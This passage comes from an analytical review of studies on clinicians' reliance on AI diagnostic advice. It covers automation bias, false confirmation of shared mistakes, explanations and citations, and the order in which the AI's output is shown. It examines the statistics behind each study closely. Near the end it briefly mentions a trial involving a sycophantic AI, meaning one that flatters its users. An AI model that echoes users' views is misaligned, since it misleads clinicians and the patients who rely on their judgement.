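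### Were the physicians really resistant?

The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that clinical expertise protected them. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* more cautiously describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

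Even the cautious version may be too strong. Without AI, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong predictions could not lower accuracy much. Each physician could expect to see about 2.5 wrong predictions. At the average accuracy without AI, a wrong prediction could have replaced a right diagnosis in only about 44 cases in the whole experiment, divided among four displays.

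The accuracy figure also wouldn't change if a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the AI, so this kind of overreliance could have been common among these physicians. To detect it, researchers would need to report how often the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

The physicians also did not accept many of the AI's correct predictions. With the AI's help, their first-listed diagnosis was correct about 33 per cent of the time and their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60 per cent of the time, both well below the AI's own accuracy. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to take advice.

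Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students. They classed people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and a higher proportion of students than physicians met this definition. But a person can meet it without deferring to the AI. At an accuracy of 11.5 per cent, someone working alone would get all of 2.5 cases wrong about 74 per cent of the time. Students who know less dermatology will also get more of the cases wrong that the AI gets wrong.

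The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had lower accuracy before they saw the AI's advice (65.8 per cent among lay people, compared with 72.5 per cent for the rest). Less able people may well defer more, but they would also be more likely to meet the definition of deferential even if they ignored the AI.

The evidence on which display helped physicians most is also weak. Their accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by about 26 points, and least with written explanations, by about 18. Zewe reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

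Written explanations did seem to help physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a colleague, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's output before or after making a first judgement. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its output first.

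### Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer

None of these experiments recorded whether clinicians thought the evidence supported the output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked physicians about this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their tool, CORA, answers multiple-choice questions on dermatology and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. These passages aren't feature evidence, since they don't come from the patient, but the physician must also decide whether they support the answer.

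Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
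|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician first wrong: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, the physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They almost never did so when the citations seemed unhelpful. The supportive-looking passages can't have established the AI's answers, because those answers were wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question.

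The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. For the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the published percentages imply that a majority saw support for 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85 per cent) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46 per cent). CORA was therefore right 93 per cent of the time when a majority saw support and 66 per cent when it didn't, compared with 87.5 per cent overall. Missing support was a useful warning, but apparent support added little to what physicians could have assumed from CORA's general accuracy. Yet they were much more likely to give up their own answer when they saw support.

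It is less clear that the citations caused them to do so. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it persuasive may have rated the passages more generously. They would then be confirming the AI's hypothesis, much as the argument about early confirmation predicts. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so they can't separate these explanations. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 48 decisions.

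### When explanations did help

Some experiments have found that clinicians are more accurate when an AI explains its output. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7 per cent when it came with an explanation. The improvement was statistically significant, although only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Highlighting the influential parts of the scan raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so any gain could have come from clinicians accepting more of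 the right ones.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The output was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument did best, with accuracy 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

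Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to find errors in the AI's reasoning, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support that. When the AI was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 30 per cent of cases with the step-by-step argument and 25 to 31 per cent with the diagnosis alone. The difference appeared when the AI was right. Radiologists then matched it in 91 to 94 per cent of cases with the argument and 81 to 90 per cent without it.

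The AI was also right more often when it had to argue step by step (80 per cent of cases, compared with 75). The format's advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for this, but was no longer statistically significant when they included only cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. On balance, the argument probably persuaded radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses, which is a different benefit from helping them catch errors.

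Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon, yet radiologists who saw one matched the AI's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The comparison is rough because the groups saw wrong diagnoses for different cases. Still, the result is a reason to test the proposal that tools should display alternatives to prevent early confirmation.

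The clearest case of explanations helping people both accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones comes from outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw a language model's written explanations agreed with 89.2 per cent of its right answers and correctly answered 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates for any display. They answered 72.5 per cent of all questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60 per cent for the AI alone.

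An LSAT question probably suits this kind of checking because it contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage and find the step that doesn't follow. Even so, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. A therapist looking at a chart of joint angles has much less information to check the AI's score against.

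## Whether clinicians defer to the score or confirm their own judgement

A therapist who changes a correct grade to match the tool's wrong one needs to doubt the tool more. But when the tool repeats a mistake the therapist has already made, the therapist needs to question their own first opinion. A warning that the AI makes mistakes probably won't help much in that case, because there is no disagreement to investigate.

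Knowing which problem is more common would also help a clinic choose cases for a second look. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over whether an AI can replace a second doctor. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's opinion unless it differs greatly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Kempt and Nagel's rule would catch many cases where a doctor might wrongly defer, because a large disagreement triggers a review, but it would miss every case where the doctor and the AI have made the same mistake.

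### Advice that matches a first opinion

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with triage advice from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the advice more and were more willing to accept it when it matched their initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

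Higher acceptance of matching advice doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone, because someone who ignored it completely would accept every recommendation that matched their diagnosis and reject all the others. The higher trust is more informative, but it isn't necessarily a bias, since a psychologist who is usually right has good reason to trust an adviser who agrees. The experiment is decent evidence that these participants didn't follow the AI blindly, but weaker evidence that agreement led them into error.

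In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested feature evidence by asking 23 health professionals, mostly doctors, whether to admit or discharge ten invented cancer patients who had COVID-19. For the first five patients, participants saw a recommendation and a risk score from 0 to 3. For the other five, they also saw a chart of SHAP contributions and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones.

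| Median time per decision | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with the tool | 48 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Participant went against the tool | 61 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias in the faster agreement, with explanations reassuring clinicians when they fit what the clinicians already think. But the researchers didn't record what anyone thought before seeing the recommendation, so the quick decisions could equally have come from people who had no firm view and adopted the tool's. Participants also always saw the explained cases second, so they may have been faster because they knew the format or were losing interest. Practice wouldn't explain why disagreements took longer, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

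However, in response to one survey question, 35 per cent of participants said that when the tool matched their own decision, they felt less reassured with the explanations than without them, while 22 per cent said they felt more reassured.

Wysocki and colleagues claim only that the timings in this experiment fit a pattern from an earlier study by Bauer and colleagues, in which people held a belief more firmly when an explanation supported it but didn't give it up when an explanation contradicted it. The experiment doesn't show that clinicians use explanations to justify a decision they have already made, although other researchers have cited it as evidence of this.

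By design, the tool was wrong about one patient in each half. It scored only the severity of COVID-19, but both patients needed admission for reasons related to their cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants wrongly discharged the first patient, and 11 wrongly discharged the second, whose score came with an explanation. These error rates are high, but without participants' judgements from before they saw the score, we can't tell how many would have discharged the patients anyway.

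### False confirmation among physicians

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, did record first judgements. Eleven physicians from three Swedish hospitals assessed young children's risk of recurrent middle ear infections (otitis media), using data from an earlier vaccine trial. They judged each child alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with SHAP feature evidence as well. The AI was right 60 per cent of the time. The physicians made 330 judgements in total, explaining their thinking aloud.

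The physicians could err by rejecting a correct prediction, giving up a correct judgement for a wrong prediction, or making a mistake of their own that matched the AI's. The last kind, false confirmation, made up over two-thirds of all errors. In these cases the physicians seemed to trust the AI blindly, with or without the feature evidence.

The physicians had made these mistakes before they saw the AI's prediction, so this share doesn't show that the AI caused two-thirds of the errors. It is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose there are 100 wrong first judgements on a question with two possible answers. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the physicians', it will repeat 40 of the mistakes and contradict the other 60. If the physicians then accept 40 of its 60 corrections, 60 errors remain, and 40 of those, or two-thirds, are false confirmations. Yet the AI has helped the physicians correct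 40 mistakes and has added none.

Rosenbacke found only a slight overall improvement in accuracy, so the tool's helpfulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same children may also have been difficult for both the physicians and the AI, since both used the same kind of data.

Unlike these observed errors, those in the second-opinion paper were simulated, using a model of how often physicians and AI err together. According to its abstract, false confirmation reduces diagnostic accuracy "to between 5% and 30%", but according to the thesis, it reduces accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The thesis wording is more plausible, because at 5 per cent accuracy physicians would almost always be wrong.

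The more the tool's mistakes overlap with the clinician's, the weaker the evidence its agreement provides. Suppose a therapist grades 70 of 100 movements correctly and the tool grades 80 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated and each wrong grade is equally likely, they will agree on about 59 movements and both be right on 56 of them, so an agreed grade is right about 95 per cent of the time. But if the tool repeats half of the therapist's 30 mistakes and corrects the rest, they will agree on 80 movements and be right on 65 of them, or about 81 per cent.

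Some overlap is likely in the stroke task because the network learned from a therapist's grades. As von Felten and colleagues explain, a model also favours the majority outcome, such as a common grade, when other outcomes are rare in its training data, and a therapist who mostly sees that outcome may well do the same.

### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias in judgements on a finer scale. They asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts made the estimates again for the same images, this time with the AI's estimate, the cells it had detected and an example of a typical tumour cell according to the AI. The AI was a real model that did very well on about half the images and made substantial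 errors on the rest.

For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran across the top of the screen, and the image blurred after three-quarters of the time had passed. The experts could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended.

To find false confirmations, the researchers kept only final estimates that were more than 5 percentage points from the reference, and only if the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. This left 216 estimates. The researchers then compared the distance between the AI's figure and the first estimate with the distance that remained at the end, and found a slope of 0.61. For every 10 points that had separated an expert from the AI, about 6 remained. (If we subtract the figures exactly as the paper defines them, this slope should be negative, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the two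 differences.)

They interpret the slope as a sign that experts stayed closer to advice that resembled their own estimate. But the same slope would appear if experts moved a fixed share of the way, however far off the advice was:

remaining distance = (1 - weight of advice) × original distance

With a weight of 0.39 on the AI's score, someone who starts 10 points from the AI ends 6.1 points away, and someone who starts 40 points away ends 24.4 points away. Both gave the AI the same weight, so neither favoured advice that was closer to their own estimate. The slope was also similar when the final estimate was close to the reference (0.52) and when it was badly wrong (0.49), so it doesn't seem to be limited to shared mistakes.

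Rosbach and colleagues recognise that fixed weights could explain the slope, so they ran a second analysis on cases where both the first and final estimates were wrong. They calculated how much each final estimate depended on the first estimate and on the AI's advice, separately for advice within 15 points of the first estimate and advice further away.

| | Advice close to first estimate | Advice further away |
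|---|---|---|
| Weight on first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |

The experts apparently gave more weight to the AI when it nearly agreed with them, as confirmation bias would predict. However, the difference between the two AI weights is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. It is also difficult to separate the effects of the first estimate and the advice on the final estimate by regression when the two are close.

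The choice of cases may even have created the gap. Suppose an expert first estimates 40, the AI gives 60, and 60 is correct. If the expert adopts the 60, the final estimate is right and the case drops out of the analysis. If the expert moves only to 50, the case stays in and counts as giving the AI low weight. This can happen only in the group with more distant advice, because the researchers kept the close cases only if the AI was wrong too. The filter removes some of the cases in which experts followed distant advice most fully.

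The confidence ratings are better evidence of false reassurance. All these estimates were wrong, yet experts were more confident in them when the AI's figure was close to their own. But experts and AI may be more likely to give similar figures for images that look easy, and the comparison doesn't account for how confident the experts were before they saw the AI's figure.

### The unexpected effect of time pressure

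Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry tend to rely on what they already believe. But the slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They suggest that hurried experts relied more on the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

Under the formula above, slopes of 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of advice of 0.35 and 0.44, so experts moved further towards the AI when they had less time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues analyse all 560 AI-assisted estimates from the same experiment. They find that the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure and describe this as stronger anchoring. The weaker confirmation bias in one paper and the stronger anchoring in the other are therefore largely the same change.

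The change is also modest, and judging by the standard errors, the difference between the slopes isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16). There is firmer evidence that experts relied more on the AI overall, with average reliance per expert rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.017). It is less clear whether this would happen in a hospital, because pathologists there are under pressure from the number of samples waiting rather than a time limit on each one.

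### The same experiment as evidence of deference

*Stuck on Suggestions* counts an estimate as correct if it falls on the same side of 25 per cent as the reference, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues found 38 cases in which an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong figure from the AI, which gives an automation bias rate of 7 per cent.

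That rate is a share of all 560 assisted estimates. The share of correct judgements that the AI overturned must be higher, because fewer than 560 first estimates were correct. The chance that a wrong figure will mislead an expert who was right must also be higher, because only some of those correct estimates were followed by a wrong AI figure.

In another 29 cases, the AI's correct figure led an expert to fix a wrong estimate. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the reference on average. The average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two measures can disagree because a small change across the 25 per cent line affects whether an estimate counts as correct, while a large change on one side of the line does not.

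Some of the 38 cases may have had little to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27 per cent could easily estimate 23 per cent two weeks later. The study would have needed a group that made both sets of estimates without the AI to measure this variation.

The experts certainly did not just copy the AI's figure. They gave it a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the reference than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference might have appeared without the AI, because a fresh look at an image can also bring an estimate closer to the truth. Still, the results suggest that experts moved nearly a third of the way towards advice worse than their own judgement.

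The 2023 mammography experiment that opened with ten correct suggestions produced much more dramatic results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, and 12 of the 40 later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 to 46 per cent, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. This gap includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, and any wrong ratings the radiologists would have chosen by themselves.

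These results come from a simulated AI that was wrong unusually often, so they are more useful as history than as an estimate for current tools. But physicians have also been ready to take bad advice in other research. The same review describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received a language model's suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions.

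Clinicians may defer to human experts as well as to computers. In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. If clinicians do defer to both, telling them to be wary of computers would address only part of the problem.

### What the measures leave out

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement. Rosbach and colleagues partly avoid this with a different measure of reliance, which ignores the direction of movement:

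reliance = |final - first| / (|final - AI| + |final - first|)

An expert who starts at 40, sees an AI figure of 60 and settles on 50 gets a reliance score of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If all three figures are 40, the formula divides zero by zero and the case drops out, as 11 of the 560 apparently did, even though these are the cases in which the AI's figure most completely confirmed the expert's. If the first estimate and the AI's figure are both 40 but the expert changes to 44, the score is 4/(4 + 4), the same 0.5 as for the expert who moved halfway towards the AI's figure, although this expert moved away from it.

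Counts of changed answers can reveal deference, but they also miss confirmation, because clinicians keep their answer when the AI confirms it. Counting every mistake that clinicians and the AI share, as Rosenbacke does, will find many false confirmations but can't show which ones the AI contributed to.

Measuring the effect of the AI's agreement requires knowing how many mistakes clinicians would have corrected without it. Suppose physicians correct 15 of 100 mistakes when they reconsider them without help, but only 2 of 100 when they learn that the AI agrees with them. The agreement would then have prevented 13 corrections. None of the experiments above includes this comparison. They give good evidence that clinicians sometimes abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and that they often keep a wrong answer when the AI gives the same one, but they don't establish that the AI's agreement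 stops clinicians from correcting themselves.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

Dratsch and colleagues' results, as given in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggest that experience helps but isn't enough.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
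| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions brought all three groups to about the same level of accuracy. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced readers then gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

The pathology experiment shows a similar tendency. Rosbach and colleagues divided experts into four groups by years of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience. That would put experts with more than 15 years' experience about 0.18 below those with less than five, but the least experienced group had only two participants. Lower reliance can also mean ignoring good advice, so it doesn't necessarily show better judgement.

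Experts who were more confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, while those who were more confident with it relied on it more. The AI may have made the latter confident and so more willing to follow it, or they may have felt confident because they had decided to follow it.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* appears to show a much sharper divide. Its tool underlines sentences in a child's records that match diagnostic criteria, then suggests whether the child has autism. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision in none of 4 cases, and fully trained clinicians did so in 4 of 6. When the suggestion was right, the trainees did slightly better, with 11 correct decisions out of 16 compared with 9.

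The pattern is plausible, but the result for wrong suggestions rests on only ten decisions, and the difference between the groups on those ten isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). Six of the ten concerned a child whose records still included a sentence the researchers had meant to remove, which said that the child had autism. The tool wrongly suggested that this child didn't have autism, so anyone who noticed the sentence could have corrected the tool without much clinical skill. Participants also saw the suggestion before they made any judgement, so the trainees' mistakes could have come from deferring to the tool or from a wrong first impression that the tool supported.

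A larger dataset seems to point in the opposite direction. Rosenbacke and two co-authors re-analysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians who worked with an AI that was 80 per cent accurate. New errors, in which the AI talked clinicians out of a right answer, cancelled most of the improvement from the mistakes it corrected. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians. (Wies, Hauser and Brinker published a reply, so readers shouldn't treat the re-analysis as settled.)

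This may be because experienced clinicians start with more right answers that wrong advice can change. Consider 100 cases with two possible diagnoses, and an AI that is wrong in 20 of them. A novice who is right 60 per cent of the time would start with the right answer in about 12 of those 20 cases and share the AI's mistake in the other 8. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time would start with the right answer in about 18 and share the mistake in 2. Even if both are equally likely to give up a right answer when the AI disagrees, the expert will make more new errors and the novice will have more false confirmations.

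Experienced clinicians are therefore less prone to false confirmation mainly because they make fewer mistakes for the AI to confirm. The mammography results suggest that experience also makes them better at resisting wrong advice, in line with Lee and Chew's finding that wrong scores reduced therapists' accuracy less than laypeople's. But experience evidently doesn't protect them fully, since the 11 practising physicians in the ear infection study, five of them with doctorates, still left many of their mistakes uncorrected when the AI agreed.

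### What clinicians do before they decide

To find out how clinicians reach their answers, researchers have to record what the clinicians look at, open on the screen or say as they work. Few of the experiments above did this, so they provide little evidence on this point.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the most direct record of attention, an eye-tracking study of breast screening. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. The way they looked at the images changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect.

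This is what we would expect from automation bias, because readers missed cancers they could often find unaided, and their eye movements suggest that the AI affected their search as well as their final decision. But the study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. It also provides little evidence about confirmation, since the readers didn't form an opinion of each image just before seeing the AI's assessment.

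The best evidence of clinicians' reasoning when they confirm their own judgement is Rosenbacke's recordings of the 11 physicians thinking aloud. Some kept to a wrong first judgement when the AI contradicted it. When the AI agreed with a wrong judgement, physicians tended not to look for more information, as we would expect from early confirmation.

However, a researcher was asking the physicians about their reasoning, which may have changed how they reasoned. People also have more to explain when they disagree with someone. A physician who silently rechecked the child's history after the AI agreed might have said no more than one who had stopped thinking about the case.

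## Whether judging before seeing the score protects the clinician

If clinicians defer too readily to a score, a clinic can hide it until they have entered their own judgement, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions. Clinicians should then be less likely to adopt the tool's answer without noticing a disagreement. But they will also have formed a hypothesis, which the score and its features may then confirm.

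Committing to a grade before seeing the score can also make clinicians reject good advice. Suppose a therapist grades 200 movements as normal or abnormal and gets 140 right, while a tool gets 160 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, only the therapist is right on 28 movements, only the tool is right on 48, and both are wrong on 12. Suppose also that the therapist ends up with the tool's grade in half of each kind of disagreement when the score is visible from the start, but in only a quarter after committing to a grade. Committing first then keeps 7 correct grades that the therapist would otherwise have lost, but misses 12 corrections and leaves the 12 shared mistakes in place.

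A procedure that only makes clinicians less willing to change their judgments helps those who are more accurate than the tool and harms those who are less accurate. To help both groups, it would have to make them better at deciding when to defer to the tool.

### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared seeing AI output from the start with seeing it after making a provisional judgement. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. The AI output showed a confidence score for each finding, with a red flag beside those at 60 per cent or more, but no feature evidence. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered provisional answers first, then saw the output and could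 revise them.

Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71 per cent of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). The difference is clearer close to the threshold, where a tiny change in the AI's confidence decides whether a flag appears. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist would mark a finding by 24 percentage points with early flags and by 11 points with late ones. The late flags can't have caused the whole 11-point increase, because the radiologists who judged first made very few revisions. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better guide to how much the early flags added.

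For findings on which radiologists usually agree, the results also distinguish right AI outputs from wrong ones:

| Radiologists' accuracy | AI from the start | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

This is the pattern we would expect if judging first made people rely less on the AI in general. The 4-point advantage on wrong outputs could easily be chance, since the standard errors are 2 and 4 points. Accuracy across all findings was 91 per cent with the AI from the start and 90 per cent with judgement first. That comparison is not very informative, because only 7 per cent of the findings were present and someone who marked nothing would have scored 93 per cent.

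The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only about 5 per cent of the time. Their final answers were therefore nearly the same as they would have been without the AI. They were safer from wrong flags mainly because they ignored nearly all flags, and a clinic could get that protection for less money by not buying the tool.

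Radiologists who judged first may also have been less likely to treat disagreement with the AI as a warning. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for radiologists who saw the flags early. These rates are noisy, because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

Judging first didn't take noticeably longer (a median of 139 seconds per image, compared with 152), but the radiologists who did it called the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just finished.

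### Physicians who judged first and then followed the AI

A study of rare hormonal diseases found nearly the opposite. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before it suggests diagnoses. On 82 difficult case reports, PULSE's first diagnosis was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for junior specialists working alone.

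Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone and then again after reading PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. The table shows the range across individuals in each group. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Judgement first | AI from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Physician right, of 35 cases PULSE got wrong | 0–3 | 3–14 |
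| Physician wrong, of 47 cases PULSE got right | 4–10 | 6–20 |

The physicians who judged first were each right on at most 3 of the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong. That looks like poor protection, but the published results don't show how many of those cases they had right before they saw the output. Cases that PULSE gets wrong may well be hard for a junior specialist too. The comparison is also between 11 different people, with all the residents in one group.

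Huang and colleagues interpret the weaker agreement in the second group to mean that physicians "preserve autonomy" when they have the AI from the start. This is possible, but the same physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in up to 20 of the 47 cases where PULSE was right, so some of that autonomy meant ignoring correct advice.

The study does show that people can still change their minds after making a first judgement. Each of the five specialists who judged first corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their initial mistakes after reading PULSE's output.

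### Sleep scorers who added but seldom removed

Neither study showed clinicians which measured inputs drove a score. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) varied both when participants saw the AI's output and what evidence came with it. Eight professional scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose sleep disorders.

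Each scorer scored four recordings, each covering about three hours of sleep. The scorer saw the AI's suggestions from the start for two recordings, and marked the other two by hand before using the AI as a quality check. Within each pair, the AI was opaque for one recording and transparent for the other. The transparent version also showed its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had contributed most to each suggestion.

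Unlike the radiologists, the scorers made many changes after their first pass, but they nearly always added events that the AI suggested and rarely deleted their own marks. With the opaque version, only one of the eight deleted anything, and with the transparent version, half deleted nothing. The developers had tuned this AI to miss as few arousals as possible, so the lack of a suggestion was a fairly good reason to doubt a mark. The scorers seem to have used the AI to find events they had missed, but not to question their own marks. The interface may have contributed, because it drew attention to the AI's suggestions but not to marks that the AI didn't share.

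Whether the additions were improvements depends on the reference. Kraft and colleagues used two:

| Average F1 | Scorers alone | Scorers after AI check | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations from the AI's training dataset | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus of the unaided scorers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Measured against the consensus, the check added an average of about 13 correct events and 34 incorrect ones per scorer. The first reference favours the AI, which learned from the same dataset, and the second favours the unaided scorers, because their own marks went into it. The scorers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so it is hard to tell who was right.

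The study's abstract reports that transparent assistance used as a check improved performance by about 30 per cent over opaque assistance. This figure is based on the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's own F1. The scorers' F1 alone was 13 per cent higher with transparent assistance (0.59) than with opaque assistance (0.52). The rest of the reported improvement comes from the AI's lower F1 on the recording used for transparent assistance (0.66, compared with 0.75). Each condition used a different recording, so differences between the recordings could explain even the 13 per cent increase.

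The same problem affects the main result on order. Scorers undercounted arousals by about 24 percentage points less when they used the AI as a check, which is a clinically important difference. But the recordings differed, and anyone who goes through a recording twice has a second chance to add events. Comparing scorers with themselves on the same recording removes the difference between recordings, but not the effect of a second pass. In that comparison, their accuracy on the total count rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with the transparent check and from 0.73 to 0.78 with the opaque one, and neither rise was statistically significant.

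The costs are easier to see:

| Median minutes per recording | Opaque AI | Transparent AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | 18 | 36 |
| Scoring by hand, then AI check | 38 | 66 |

Some of the extra time with the transparent version came from the study's rules, which required scorers to engage with the explanations. The scorers also got faster with practice. Six of the eight still preferred to have the AI from the start. One of them finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had marked, and so could not have found any arousal the AI had missed.

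### When the AI sees the first judgement

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the only large randomised comparison of the two orders among these studies. It is the published version of the trial mentioned earlier for its sycophantic AI. Seventy US physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven could use the AI's analysis from the start. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs.

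Graders scored each case on reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who started with the AI averaged 85 per cent and those who answered first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

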